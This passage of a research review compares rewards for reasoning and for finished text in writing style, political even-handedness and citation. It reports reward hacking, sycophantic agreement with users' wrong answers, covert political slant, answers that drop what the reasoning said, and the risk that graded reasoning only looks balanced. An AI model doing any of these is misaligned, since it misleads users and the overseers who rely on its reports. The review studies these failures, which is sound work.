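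The trained models averaged 0.984 for Austen, 0.962 for Twain, 0.819 for Hardy and 0.807 for Dickens. The best model without this training, which was 15 times larger, scored between 0.370 and 0.663. But the same network supplied both the reward and the test scores. A story scores 1 when it is closer to the author's text than about three quarters of genuine same-author pairs are to each other. The average Austen imitation nearly reaches that level, which suggests that the model learned what the network rewards as well as how Austen writes. Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect shared vocabulary and subject matter. They also found that the model missed some conspicuous features, such as the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities* and the dialect in *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*.

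### Teaching a model to revise

People often fix the style of a text when they revise it, so a model that learned to revise in its reasoning chain might write better. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested whether reasoning helps with writing by comparing three reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly. Reasoning raised scores by 0.3% to 1.2% on two writing benchmarks, WritingBench and HelloBench, and by 7% to 11% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems. On the harder AIME 2025, it roughly doubled or tripled scores.

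The team then had another model label the steps in the reasoning chains. The models often checked their results and abandoned approaches that failed in mathematics, but when writing they mostly divided the task into parts and rarely reviewed their drafts. The team concluded that this lack of revision explains the small gains. That is plausible, although a judge's scores may also be too coarse to detect modest improvements.

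To supply the missing behaviour, Liu, Zhang and colleagues built training examples from exchanges between two models:

1. A writer model produces a draft.
2. A judge model scores it against a rubric and explains what is wrong.
3. The writer restates the criticism as its own reflection, proposes a fix, and rewrites the draft.
4. The judge scores the new version, and the team keeps the revision only if the score rises.

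The cycle stops when the draft reaches a target score or after three rounds. In the resulting training example, the first draft and the successful reflections form the reasoning chain, and the last good version is the answer. The doubts in these chains therefore came from the judge, but the prompts had the writer phrase them as second thoughts, with openings such as "Wait, I found that...".

The team trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 of these examples and then applied reinforcement learning on 5,000 further requests. In the second stage, a judge compares the finished text with a strong reference text. The answer reward $R_a$ is 1 if the model's text is better, 0.5 if the two are equal and 0 if it is worse. For the process reward, a judge picks out each reflection in the chain and checks whether the problem is real, whether the proposed fix fits the rubric, and whether the final text carries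 it out. A reflection scores +1 if it passes all three checks and −1 otherwise, and $R_p$ is the average over all reflections. The total is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.25\,R_a + 0.75\,R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ R_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition is there to prevent reward hacking. Without it, a model could earn reward for sensible-looking reflections attached to a poor text. Some examples show what the formula rewards:

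| Finished text, compared with the reference | Reflections that pass | $R_a$ | $R_p$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | All | 1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Equal | All | 0.5 | +1 | 0.875 |
| Better | Three in four | 1 | +0.5 | 0.625 |
| Worse | All | 0 | Not counted | 0 |
| Better | None | 1 | −1 | −0.50 |

The condition works in only one direction. Because the process carries three quarters of the weight, the formula can penalize good writing that follows poor reflections. A text that equals the reference, with flawless reflections, earns more than a better text with one bad reflection in four. A text that beats the reference after useless reflections also earns less than one that loses to it.

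Because the process reward is an average, adding reflections doesn't raise the model's score, and dropping doubtful ones can. Averaging avoids the failure described in *Stop Summation*, where adding up step scores led a solver to write more and more steps. The third check also depends on the finished text, so this process reward is partly an outcome reward.

### With and without the process reward

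Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once with the answer reward alone and once with the process reward added. Besides WritingBench, they tested both models on DeepResearch Gym, where a model writes reports from supplied sources, and DiscoX, which tests Chinese–English translation of long expert texts.

| Measure | Answer reward only | With process reward |
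|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, overall | 82.22 | 83.80 |
| DeepResearch Gym, key points covered | 71.63 | 72.50 |
| DeepResearch Gym, report quality | 7.46 | 7.80 |
| DiscoX, accuracy | 23.16 | 23.50 |
| DiscoX, fluency | 10.91 | 10.82 |
| DiscoX, appropriateness | 10.95 | 10.90 |

The reasoning chains also became about 20% shorter, which saves money for anyone who pays by the token. But fluency and appropriateness, the two measures closest to style, did not improve. Both fell, but by too little to call it a loss, particularly since the table gives only one score per method and no spread across runs. The small gains should be read with the same caution.

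The revisions dealt mostly with content. The team classified the reflections that had helped on WritingBench and found that 70% improved general quality, meaning completeness, clarity, coherence and depth. Another 20% corrected facts or logic, and 10% made the text meet an explicit requirement, which can include its format. In one published example, the model plans an anniversary week for a shopping centre. Over seven reflections, it identifies an overlap between a light show and a celebrity appearance, raises the celebrities' fees, adds missing shops to a discount list and sets targets for visitor numbers, but does not address the tone in any of them.

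This may be due more to the rubrics than to process rewards in general. A proposed fix passes only if it fits the rubric, and the rubrics mainly covered the information each request called for and general qualities such as fluency and creativity. If a rubric doesn't cover register, training does little to reward the model for revising it. Researchers could repeat the experiment with rubrics that cover register, but nobody has published such a test.

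Other choices in the same project had larger effects than the process reward. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the revision examples raised its WritingBench score from 71.84 to 80.71, before any reinforcement learning. Training on only the final texts from those examples raised it to 76.70, so including the revisions added about four points. In a separate test that started from the original model, replacing a judge's absolute grades with comparisons against a reference text raised the score from 73.42 to 78.42. The gain from this change to the outcome reward was about three times the gain from adding the process reward, though the original model had more room to improve.

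The judges in this study deserve more trust than the one in the Austen experiment, because the model that supplied the training rewards did not grade the tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied both rewards, WritingBench has its own trained grader, and a Claude model graded the other two benchmarks. The team reports that the share of sound reflections rose with the process reward, from 0.660 to 0.805 on the team's own scale. That measure uses the same three checks as the reward, so the rise mainly confirms that training worked as intended. Three human experts accepted about 90% of the judge models' rubric scores on 100 sample texts. However, they were reviewing existing scores, and it is easier to agree with a reasonable score than to reach the same one independently.

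A second comparison measures the quality of ideas in research proposals, not their style. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for papers, simulates debates, challenges assumptions and then writes a proposal. Their process reward scores each action for opening a new direction and for contributing to the final text. With this reward added, a judge found 61.61% of proposals more original than a reference, up from 56.32%. But the share with higher predicted citation impact fell from 29.89% to 26.20%, and the proposals covered a narrower range of research approaches.

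In a simpler version of the agent, which could not choose how adventurous each action should be, the same process reward cut the originality figure from 46.60% to 6.54%. Kargupta and colleagues kept outcome-only training as their main method. As in *R²-Write*, the process reward improved what it scored most directly but did not reliably improve other qualities.

*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rewarding a model for thinking about style. The model plays fictional characters, and before each reply it must say which aspects of the character matter, choosing from ten that include style, knowledge and emotion. It earns reward for choosing the same aspect as a reference label and for describing it in similar words. It also earns reward for overlap between its reply and a reference reply. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher for keeping to what its character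 should remember, at 4.444 compared with 3.938, but its score for sounding human fell from 3.120 to 3.030. Because the rewards for reasoning and reply were used together, we can't tell from these figures how the reasoning reward affected style.

### Rewarding only the finished text

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) report separate style scores in *Writer-R1* but used no process reward. For each writing request, a model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges them into five to eight, and describes what each level of performance looks like. A judge model then scores every finished text on each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. The team scores whole texts and updates the model at that level because organisation, support and consistency depend on how the parts relate, so a score may not be due to any single word.

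On WritingBench's style category, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.75 to 0.88 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.78 to 0.90. Scores for format and length also improved. The smaller model's average score from four human experts, who rated anonymous texts, rose from 0.546 to 0.708, so the improvement is not limited to one judge model's scores.

Only part of it comes from the reward, however. The trained model also receives a rubric with every new request, written for it by a small companion model, while the original model sees the bare request. The overall scores of the smaller model show how the gains built up:

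| Stage | WritingBench, overall |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.681 |
| Imitation of good texts, without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation with rubrics in the prompt | 0.816 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

Reinforcement learning contributed 0.047 of the total gain of 0.182. Zhao and colleagues do not break down the style score by stage, so the reward's effect on style is unknown. Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the model in detail what a good text would look like, which does not require scoring how it drafts.

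Both projects trained Qwen3-8B, so their results are roughly comparable. *Writer-R1* added about 16 points on WritingBench and *R²-Write* about 12. On HelloBench, where the two teams used different judges, *Writer-R1* added 5 points and *R²-Write* 10. The projects also differ in their training texts and in what the model sees at test time. These numbers give no clear reason to prefer rewarding the revisions over rewarding the result.

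Rewarding style alone can work poorly even when style is all the developer wants. *AuthorMix* (2026), which studies rewriting texts in a given author's style, compares a reward for style alone with one that weights style and preserved meaning equally. The style-only version moved the text less far toward the target style, scoring 0.11 against 0.15. The test covered only 20 pairs of source and target, but it also included scoring models not used in training, a precaution the Austen experiment lacked.

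### Stock phrases and credit for single words

Judge models tend to reward certain surface features wherever they appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes inflated length and formatting as a common way of gaming rubric rewards, so it checks that its gains remain after correcting for both. *POLARIS* (2026), which studies long stories, includes predictability and cliché among the faults its judge looks for.

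Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, observed this kind of gaming during training. Their judge scores a model's reasoning about a character and its reply separately, and the reward combines both scores with a format check. As the reward rose, the model kept producing stock gestures and lines that would suit almost any character. Because every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, a stock phrase in a successful reply gets as much credit as a phrase that only this character would use.

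Researchers had tried to reward individual words before reasoning models existed. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model to rewrite single sentences, such as turning "the pizza was rather bland" into "the pizza was quite delicious". They used a style classifier to find the words that carry the style. If the classifier gives the rewritten sentence a 90% chance of having the target style, each of those words gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the other words get no style reward. Separate scores measure fluency and how well the content is preserved.

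The team compared this with the usual method at the time, which estimated each word's value by completing the sentence from that point, much as *Math-Shepherd* later did with steps. Human raters judged the new method's overall quality 22% better, and training needed 2.5 times fewer samples. The style score still comes from the finished sentence, and the method divides it among the words that seem responsible. This is much easier when style depends on words like "bland" and "delicious" than when it depends on the rhythm of a 1,500-word story. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) combines a score for the whole sentence with one for its choice of words.

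Xu, Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to role-play without a style classifier. For each token, they compare how uncertain the model is about what comes next with and without the character's profile:

$$s_t = H(p_t^-) - H(p_t^+)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the profile. A token counts as specific to the role if the difference is large in either direction. Training then gives that token more credit in good replies and a smaller penalty in bad ones.

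The measure is meant to find words that depend on the profile, but it can miss them because it compares only how uncertain the model is with and without the profile. For example, without a profile the model might open with "Hello" 90% of the time and "Hi" 10% of the time, and a pirate's profile might change this to "Ahoy" 90% and "Avast" 10%. Both words have changed, but the uncertainty is the same, so $s_t$ is zero and "Ahoy" counts as generic.

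Even so, the weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the role-play benchmark CoSER from 45.82 to 47.74. Fidelity to the character, which is scored separately, was 37.42 in the untrained model. After the model learned the new reasoning scheme and went through ordinary group-relative training, its average rose but its fidelity fell to 34.45. With the weighting, fidelity returned to about the untrained level, at 37.50.

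## How is stance controlled, and could rewarding the reasoning help?

Rewarding only finished answers can make a model treat opposing political topics much more evenly. Rewarding the reasoning might do better, since it could require the model to consider the best case for each side, but no published study has compared the two approaches on political questions.

### Open and covert stance

A model takes an open stance when it declares a position, for example by agreeing that cities should limit rents. Researchers usually measure open stance with questionnaires. One of these, the Political Compass Test, uses respondents' level of agreement with 62 propositions to place them on an economic axis and a social axis.

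The result depends heavily on how the researchers ask. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight models under 300 combinations of conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the scores. A score near the centre doesn't prove moderation, because random answers also average out there. The apparent politics of the person asking may matter too. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an audit that asks models the same 587 questions with no introduction, with the asker introduced as a progressive Democrat, and with the asker introduced as a conservative Republican.

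A model takes a covert stance when it treats two sides unevenly without declaring a position. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity and its institutions when asked to criticise the religion, but when asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to attack the religion and criticised particular laws, governments and movements instead. The paper lists 38 techniques that can produce this unevenness, including hedging only the inconvenient facts, demanding more evidence from one side, and placing one side's best point just before a "but".

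Nearly all of these techniques are defensible in a single text. Suppose a model argues for rent control in 400 words with one caveat, and against it in 250 words with four. The four caveats may all be true, and a careful writer might well include them, so someone who reads only the second answer, or grades it sentence by sentence, has no reason to object. A scorer can find the slant only by comparing answers to mirrored prompts, which make the same request about each side.

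How fair the comparison is depends on how the topics are paired. Phan and colleagues match socialism with capitalism and gun control with Second Amendment rights, which seems reasonable, but they also match empathy with logic and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. If the evidence against one side of a pair is stronger, a well-informed writer will treat the two sides differently, and the test will count that as bias.

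### Rewarding balance and helpfulness together

The test uses 50 pairs of topics. For each topic, the model has to describe how good, how bad, how right and how wrong it is, with each request phrased five ways, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. One judge model rates the difference in rhetoric between the two answers in each pair as absent, slight or frequent, and the average rating is the model's sentiment consistency. A second judge rates how fully each answer, read separately, does what the user asked, and the average of those ratings is the model's helpfulness consistency.

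A model can do well on either measure by taking a shortcut. It can hedge on everything, which makes its answers symmetrical but useless, or it can go along with whatever the prompt asks for, which makes them helpful but means it can still use more loaded words or fewer caveats for the side it favours. Phan and colleagues expect training on one goal alone to push a model into the corresponding shortcut, so their method, Political Consistency Training, rewards both.

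The training data came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which the team narrowed to about 500 political topics. Half of the 1,000 training prompts ask for one side, as in "Tell me how bad X is", and the reward for these depends only on helpfulness, ranging from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a full and thoughtful answer. The other half ask neutrally, as in "Tell me about X". For each of these topics, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two texts in advance with a hidden political spin, one left-wing and one right-wing. The judge places the model's answer between these two texts on a scale from 1 to 5.

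During training, then, the judge never sees answers to mirrored prompts. It reads one answer at a time, and the two slanted texts provide the comparison that a single answer lacks. The reward $r$ for an answer $y$ to a neutral prompt is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{bias}}(b)\cdot r_{\text{aux-help}}(h)$$

where $b$ is the position between the two texts and $h$ is a second score for substance. The balance term is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. The substance term is 0 for a broken answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for a substantive answer. Multiplying them gives these rewards:

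| Position between the slanted texts | Broken answer | Fence-sitting | Substantive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| One step to either side | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Either end | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Adding the two terms would have given a broken but balanced answer (4 + 0) the same score as a substantive but heavily slanted one (1 + 3). Multiplying them gives the broken answer zero. The scores also reflect a judgment that a substantive answer with a slight lean (6) is better than balanced fence-sitting (4).

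Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and compared it with larger commercial models:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |
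| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |

The two rows for Claude Opus 4.7 show a trade-off between symmetry and helpfulness. When the team added the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, symmetry rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount. The older Claude 3 Opus is an extreme case, with the third-highest sentiment consistency in the table and by far the lowest helpfulness.

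Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the training rewards and GPT-5.5 graded the test, so the gain isn't limited to the judge used in training. Three other judges, including Gemini, scored the trained model between 45.2% and 59.8% for sentiment consistency, and all three ranked it first overall. The scores vary widely for the same set of answers, which suggests that the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

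The name "helpfulness consistency" is a little misleading, because the measure averages scores for separate answers. A model that helped fully with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that gave partial help to both. A separate benchmark published by Anthropic gives better evidence of equal help, because it directly compares how a model handles opposing requests. Qwen3-14B's score on that benchmark rose from 82% to 98%.

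The model's open stance changed less. On a scale where a simulated Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney scores +9.5, its preferences between policies moved from −8.1 to −5.0. So a model can become much more even-handed in its political writing and still lean left when it has to choose between policies.

The method's main weakness is that it defines balance as the midpoint between two slanted texts. If one model writes both texts and makes one side's spin weaker, the midpoint shifts. The team checked for this and found that more than half of GPT-5.5's pairs were too similar to use, while nearly all of Gemini's were clearly different. But even when both texts are equally strong, the truth may not be halfway between them. If most of the evidence about one effect of rent control supports the same conclusion, a fair account should reflect that, and the team's list of manipulative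 techniques includes giving equal weight to unequal arguments. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly.

### When every training text is slanted

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, where the developer has no balanced texts or unbiased judge. Each training example comes with a description of the kind of evaluator the text was meant to satisfy. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the training data and relies on the model to generalise to it.

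To test this, the team generated 3,240 pairs of opposing prompts on political and social topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt under four editorial profiles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. Under the progressive profiles, it gave strong answers to progressive prompts and weak answers to conservative ones, and under the conservative profiles it did the reverse. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate these answers, using prompts labelled with the profile. At test time, they used the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training.

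Two control models learned from the same answers, one without labels and one with the labels shuffled. The shuffled version checks whether extra text in the prompt helps by itself. On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, a judge model rated these shares of the answers even-handed:

| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
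| No training at all | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct labels recovered nearly half of the even-handedness lost through training on slanted texts. The untrained model, given the same "unbiased" instruction, was still by far the most even-handed. Labels are therefore useful mainly when a developer can't avoid slanted data. Harris and colleagues treat the size of the effect as only a rough indication, because the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training texts.

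This experiment used imitation, without any reward. The team also tried labels with reinforcement learning on simple addition, where the reward encouraged the model to agree with users' wrong answers. Labels describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed cut false agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine training runs failed to learn the behaviour. Nobody has yet combined the labels with a reward for political balance.

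### What neutral text can leave in place

Both methods assess a model by its text. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked inside a model whose text was already neutral, comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained as an assistant. The earlier version, which continues whatever text it receives, completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The assistant version described the policy neutrally.

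To detect partisanship in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, Tam first trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts the writer's party from the activations at one layer. It defines a direction in the space of activations, with Republican text toward one end and Democratic text toward the other. Tam then ran 84 sentence openings through both versions. Their positions along this direction spanned 1.75 units in the earlier version and 0.40 in the assistant.

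Next she trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Five features corresponded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. These were sometimes active in the earlier version but inactive in the assistant on all 84 openings.

Finally, Tam added some of the features to the activations while the models generated text. With the anti-Biden feature added, the earlier version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant still gave a balanced description. She concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it, and she calls the assistant's neutrality functional rather than structural.

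"Disconnected" is probably too strong, because earlier work on the same assistant reversed its stance on some prompts by pushing its activations along the whole partisan direction. At the same setting, that push moves the activations about eight times as far along the partisan scale as the anti-Biden feature does, so small pushes may simply not be enough to change the assistant's stance. The study covers just one model, whose training involved no reinforcement learning, so it can't show how rewarding outputs affects partisan structure.

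It does suggest that rewarding outputs could leave a lean inside the network. Once every answer to the training prompts looks balanced, the reward no longer drives changes to the network, and the lean could reappear under conditions that training didn't cover. Tam suspects that a long conversation in which users reveal their politics might be enough to bring it back, though she did not test this. Developers who reward outputs should therefore include prompts from openly partisan users in both training and testing.

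Removing the structure altogether may not be desirable, since a model can't present the best cases for and against rent control unless it can tell them apart. Rewarding the reasoning wouldn't remove the structure either, because the reasoning chain is also text that the network produces.

### The case for grading the reasoning

If a text on rent control omits an argument, a reader can't tell whether the writer considered it and found it weak or never thought of it. The model could be rewarded for stating the best argument on each side in its reasoning, as its supporters would put it, before drafting. The grader could then look for specific arguments instead of trying to judge whether the final text is biased. A missing argument would also be easier to correct, because the reward would apply to the stage at which the model overlooked it.

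Such grading needs a standard that doesn't depend on the conclusion, and there is some evidence that one is possible. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. The criteria include identifying who is affected and explaining how competing considerations interact. To check for bias, the team asked experts to write good reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant, while deliberately worse reasoning scored differently.

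That result is encouraging for disputed political questions, where people also reach opposite conclusions by sound reasoning. But the experts who wrote the test cases were not trying to exploit the rubric, and training would push a model to do so. *MoReBench* also reports that longer texts tend to score higher on such benchmarks because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. A model in training could learn to recite every standard argument without weighing any of them.

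The closest training study rewards the form of political reasoning but not its content. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to answer policy questions as particular Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters would. Each model writes a short rationale and then chooses an answer. It earns 1 point if the answer matches the one actually given by the candidate, party or voter, and up to 1 more for putting the required markers in the right places. It loses 0.01 points for every token by which the rationale misses a target length.

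This works fairly well for open stance, where a survey answer can serve as an answer key. For the Swiss candidates, adding reinforcement learning after imitation training raised the largest model's F1 score from 67.6 to 70.7. It did not help in every case, and one smaller model got worse at predicting American voters. In one example, Llama first rejected the statement that unequal chances in life are not a big problem, on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training to match a right-wing voter, it agreed with the statement, and its rationale still appealed to opportunity but now included the claim that some inequality is necessary. Berdoz and colleagues did not vary the reward for reasoning, so their results do not show whether grading the content of the reasoning would have produced fairer answers.

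Other projects come close. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) rewards the quality of a model's reasoning as it writes persuasive replies to academic reviewers, and the model itself does the grading. *PoliticsBench* (2026) collects models' thoughts as well as their responses in political role-play, but only to evaluate them. To settle the question, someone would have to train two copies of a model on the same political prompts, grade the reasoning of only one, and compare their answers to mirrored prompts.

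### Does balanced reasoning produce a balanced answer?

Uesato and colleagues warned that written steps may not represent the computation behind an answer. A simpler problem in politics is that the model may leave out of its answer what it wrote in its reasoning. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored. For 72 of them, the reasoning chain mentioned keywords from the prompt but the final answer contained none. This never happened with 20 topics chosen as uncontroversial.

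The audit shows that frank reasoning can come before an evasive answer, though counting keywords is a crude measure because an answer can discuss an event without naming it. A grader that rewarded only the reasoning for covering the topic could have given full marks to the attempts with frank reasoning and evasive answers.

Reasoning seems to affect stance, though not necessarily for the better. Debevc and colleagues found that asking a model to reason in writing before it chose an option systematically changed its measured political position. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that answer directly, using 30 scenarios that test for biases such as framing and confirmation bias, and found the reasoning models no less biased. The scenarios were not political, but the result is evidence against the idea that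 longer reasoning alone will make a model fairer.

A developer could reward the reasoning only when its arguments appear in the answer. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trains models to write scientific arguments, gives agreement between reasoning and answer a weight of 0.2 in its reward. For a neutral explainer on rent control, the grader could check that the answer presents the best case for each side with comparable space and caveats. But this mostly checks the output, and a developer could do it without grading the reasoning. It would also be the wrong check when a user asks for only one side.

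Grading the chain of thought for balance also carries the risk that Korbak and colleagues describe. The model could learn to write reasoning that looks balanced even if it still favors one side.

### The grader's own leanings

In practice, a judge model with leanings of its own would usually decide what the best argument on each side is. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the training data of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by factors of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models (r = 0.88), and this correlation was mostly present before the models were trained as assistants. A correlation over so few issues can't prove that the data caused the models' lean, but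 a judge model trained on similar text may well have the same lean.

In the same study, Ceron and colleagues classified the documents with a combination of two language models. When tested on news articles that people had already labelled, the combination recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If a judge with the same weakness graded reasoning for balance, it would accept left-leaning chains as neutral more often than right-leaning ones, and training would reinforce the left-leaning bias.

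Judges of finished answers have the same problem, but mirrored prompts offer some protection because the judge can compare how the model handled the same request for each side. Developers could compare reasoning chains in the same way, but each judgment would require many more long texts. They could also use the labels of Harris and colleagues to tell the model which way its grader leans. Harris and colleagues knew exactly what the slant was because they had created it, but a developer would first have to measure a real judge's leanings.

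## Is sourcing better rewarded in the search or in the finished answer?

The best results so far come from rewarding both the search and the finished answer. Training on scores for finished reports has made citations much more accurate, and in one controlled comparison, rewarding individual searches as well led to better reports. But neither kind of reward can establish whether the model relied on the pages it cites.

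### What a citation can get wrong

Step rewards suit sourcing better than style or stance because sourcing steps leave a record, much of which the model did not write. A research agent's log contains each query and the pages it returned. A judge model can check whether a page covers what the report needs and whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. These checks usually have a definite answer, unlike judgments of an essay's opening or the slant of a single text.

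A citation raises three separate questions: whether the claim is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether the model relied on that page when it wrote the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the last question with a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and is given a document that states this fact. If the model answers from memory and then cites the document because it agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful, since the paper's definition of faithfulness requires the answer to causally depend on the document.

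Now suppose the text on rent control says that landlords took one in ten flats off the rental market after a city extended its controls. (The figure is invented.) The model could have arrived at the sentence and its citation in several ways:

- It remembers the figure from training and cites the city's guide to registering a lease, which contains no such figure.
- It remembers the figure, searches for a page that agrees, and cites a housing study that reports one in ten.
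- It has no figure in mind, searches for the effects of rent control on supply, opens the same study and takes the figure from it.

Someone reading a lease guide that cites a housing study for a figure can't tell whether the model found the study before or after settling on the figure, because the text would be the same either way. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to check the figure. It matters more when studies disagree, because a model that searches for support will tend to pass over studies that contradict its figure. The text can then be slanted even if every cited study supports the claim it is cited for. A supporting citation also doesn't guarantee that the figure is true, since the study itself may be wrong.

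### Correct answers with less evidence

Training a model to reason by rewarding only its final answers can increase factual errors in the reasoning, even when more of the answers are correct. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models trained this way make more false or fabricated statements in their reasoning chains. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes hallucination as more severe in reasoning models than in models that answer directly. Errors in the reasoning don't always reach the answer, so these findings don't establish how accurate the finished text is.

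In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter search agent with a reward for correct answers only and measured the effect on its sourcing. The agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, rose from 12.2% to 16.0%. But on a subset of those questions, it cited an average of 3.5 pages, down from 3.8 before this training. A full solution needed about ten facts, and the cited pages supported 5.3 of them, down from 6.2. In their case studies, the agent had learned to answer from the last few clues in a question without checking the others.

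One remedy is to reward factual accuracy directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does this for long answers with a reward that combines precision (how much of what the answer states is correct), level of detail and relevance. If only precision were rewarded, a model could score well by stating very little. Rewarding detail as well discourages this, but the model can still write at length about something it knows well instead of the question. The relevance component discourages such answers, for example an accurate history of a city's trams in response to a question about rent control.

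Other projects score facts in the reasoning chain. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* proposes FSPO, in which an automated verifier checks whether the supplied evidence entails each sentence of the reasoning. Training then uses the results to adjust the credit for individual tokens. *KnowRL* (2025) also scores the facts in the reasoning but compares whole attempts, so the sound and unsound sentences in an attempt are rewarded or penalised together. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* argues that existing methods still fail to penalise unfaithful steps precisely.

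These methods grade the text of the reasoning chain, which carries the risk to transparency that Korbak and colleagues describe. FSPO's verifier checks only whether the supplied evidence supports a statement, so it will approve a false statement if the evidence contains the same error. Rewards for searches and citations share that limitation, but they can be given without grading the wording of the reasoning.

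### From scoring the report to scoring the search

Developers trained models to cite sources before reasoning models existed. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) browsed the web and collected references, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with verbatim quotes. Both learned from people's judgments of finished answers.

Newer systems use judge models, and they differ in how much the reward depends on the search. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mainly score the finished report. *Chaining the Evidence* uses a reward called CaRR, which also scores the final response but checks it against the pages the agent retrieved. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives credit to individual searches.

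| Method, with date of first release | What the judge scores | What gets the credit | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, November 2025 | The report and its citations | The whole attempt | 65.6 after reinforcement learning, 53.9 before (four benchmarks) |
| DeepRubric, June 2026 | The report and its citations | The whole attempt | 68.3, against 68.2 for a DR Tulu checkpoint (three benchmarks) |
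| CaRR, January 2026 | Facts that cited pages support and that connect to the answer | The whole attempt, if the answer is correct | 43.0, against 37.0 with a reward for correct answers only (four benchmarks) |
| Dr.Credit, September 2026 | The report, its citations, and what each search or page adds | The whole attempt and each search turn | 61.7, against 58.2 without credit for searches (four benchmarks) |

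The rows use different sets of benchmarks, so a higher score in one row doesn't mean a better method. All four systems start from open Qwen3 models. The CaRR figures are for the 30-billion-parameter agent, tested with a longer context than it had in training. The other three systems have 8 billion parameters.

### DR Tulu and its citation reward

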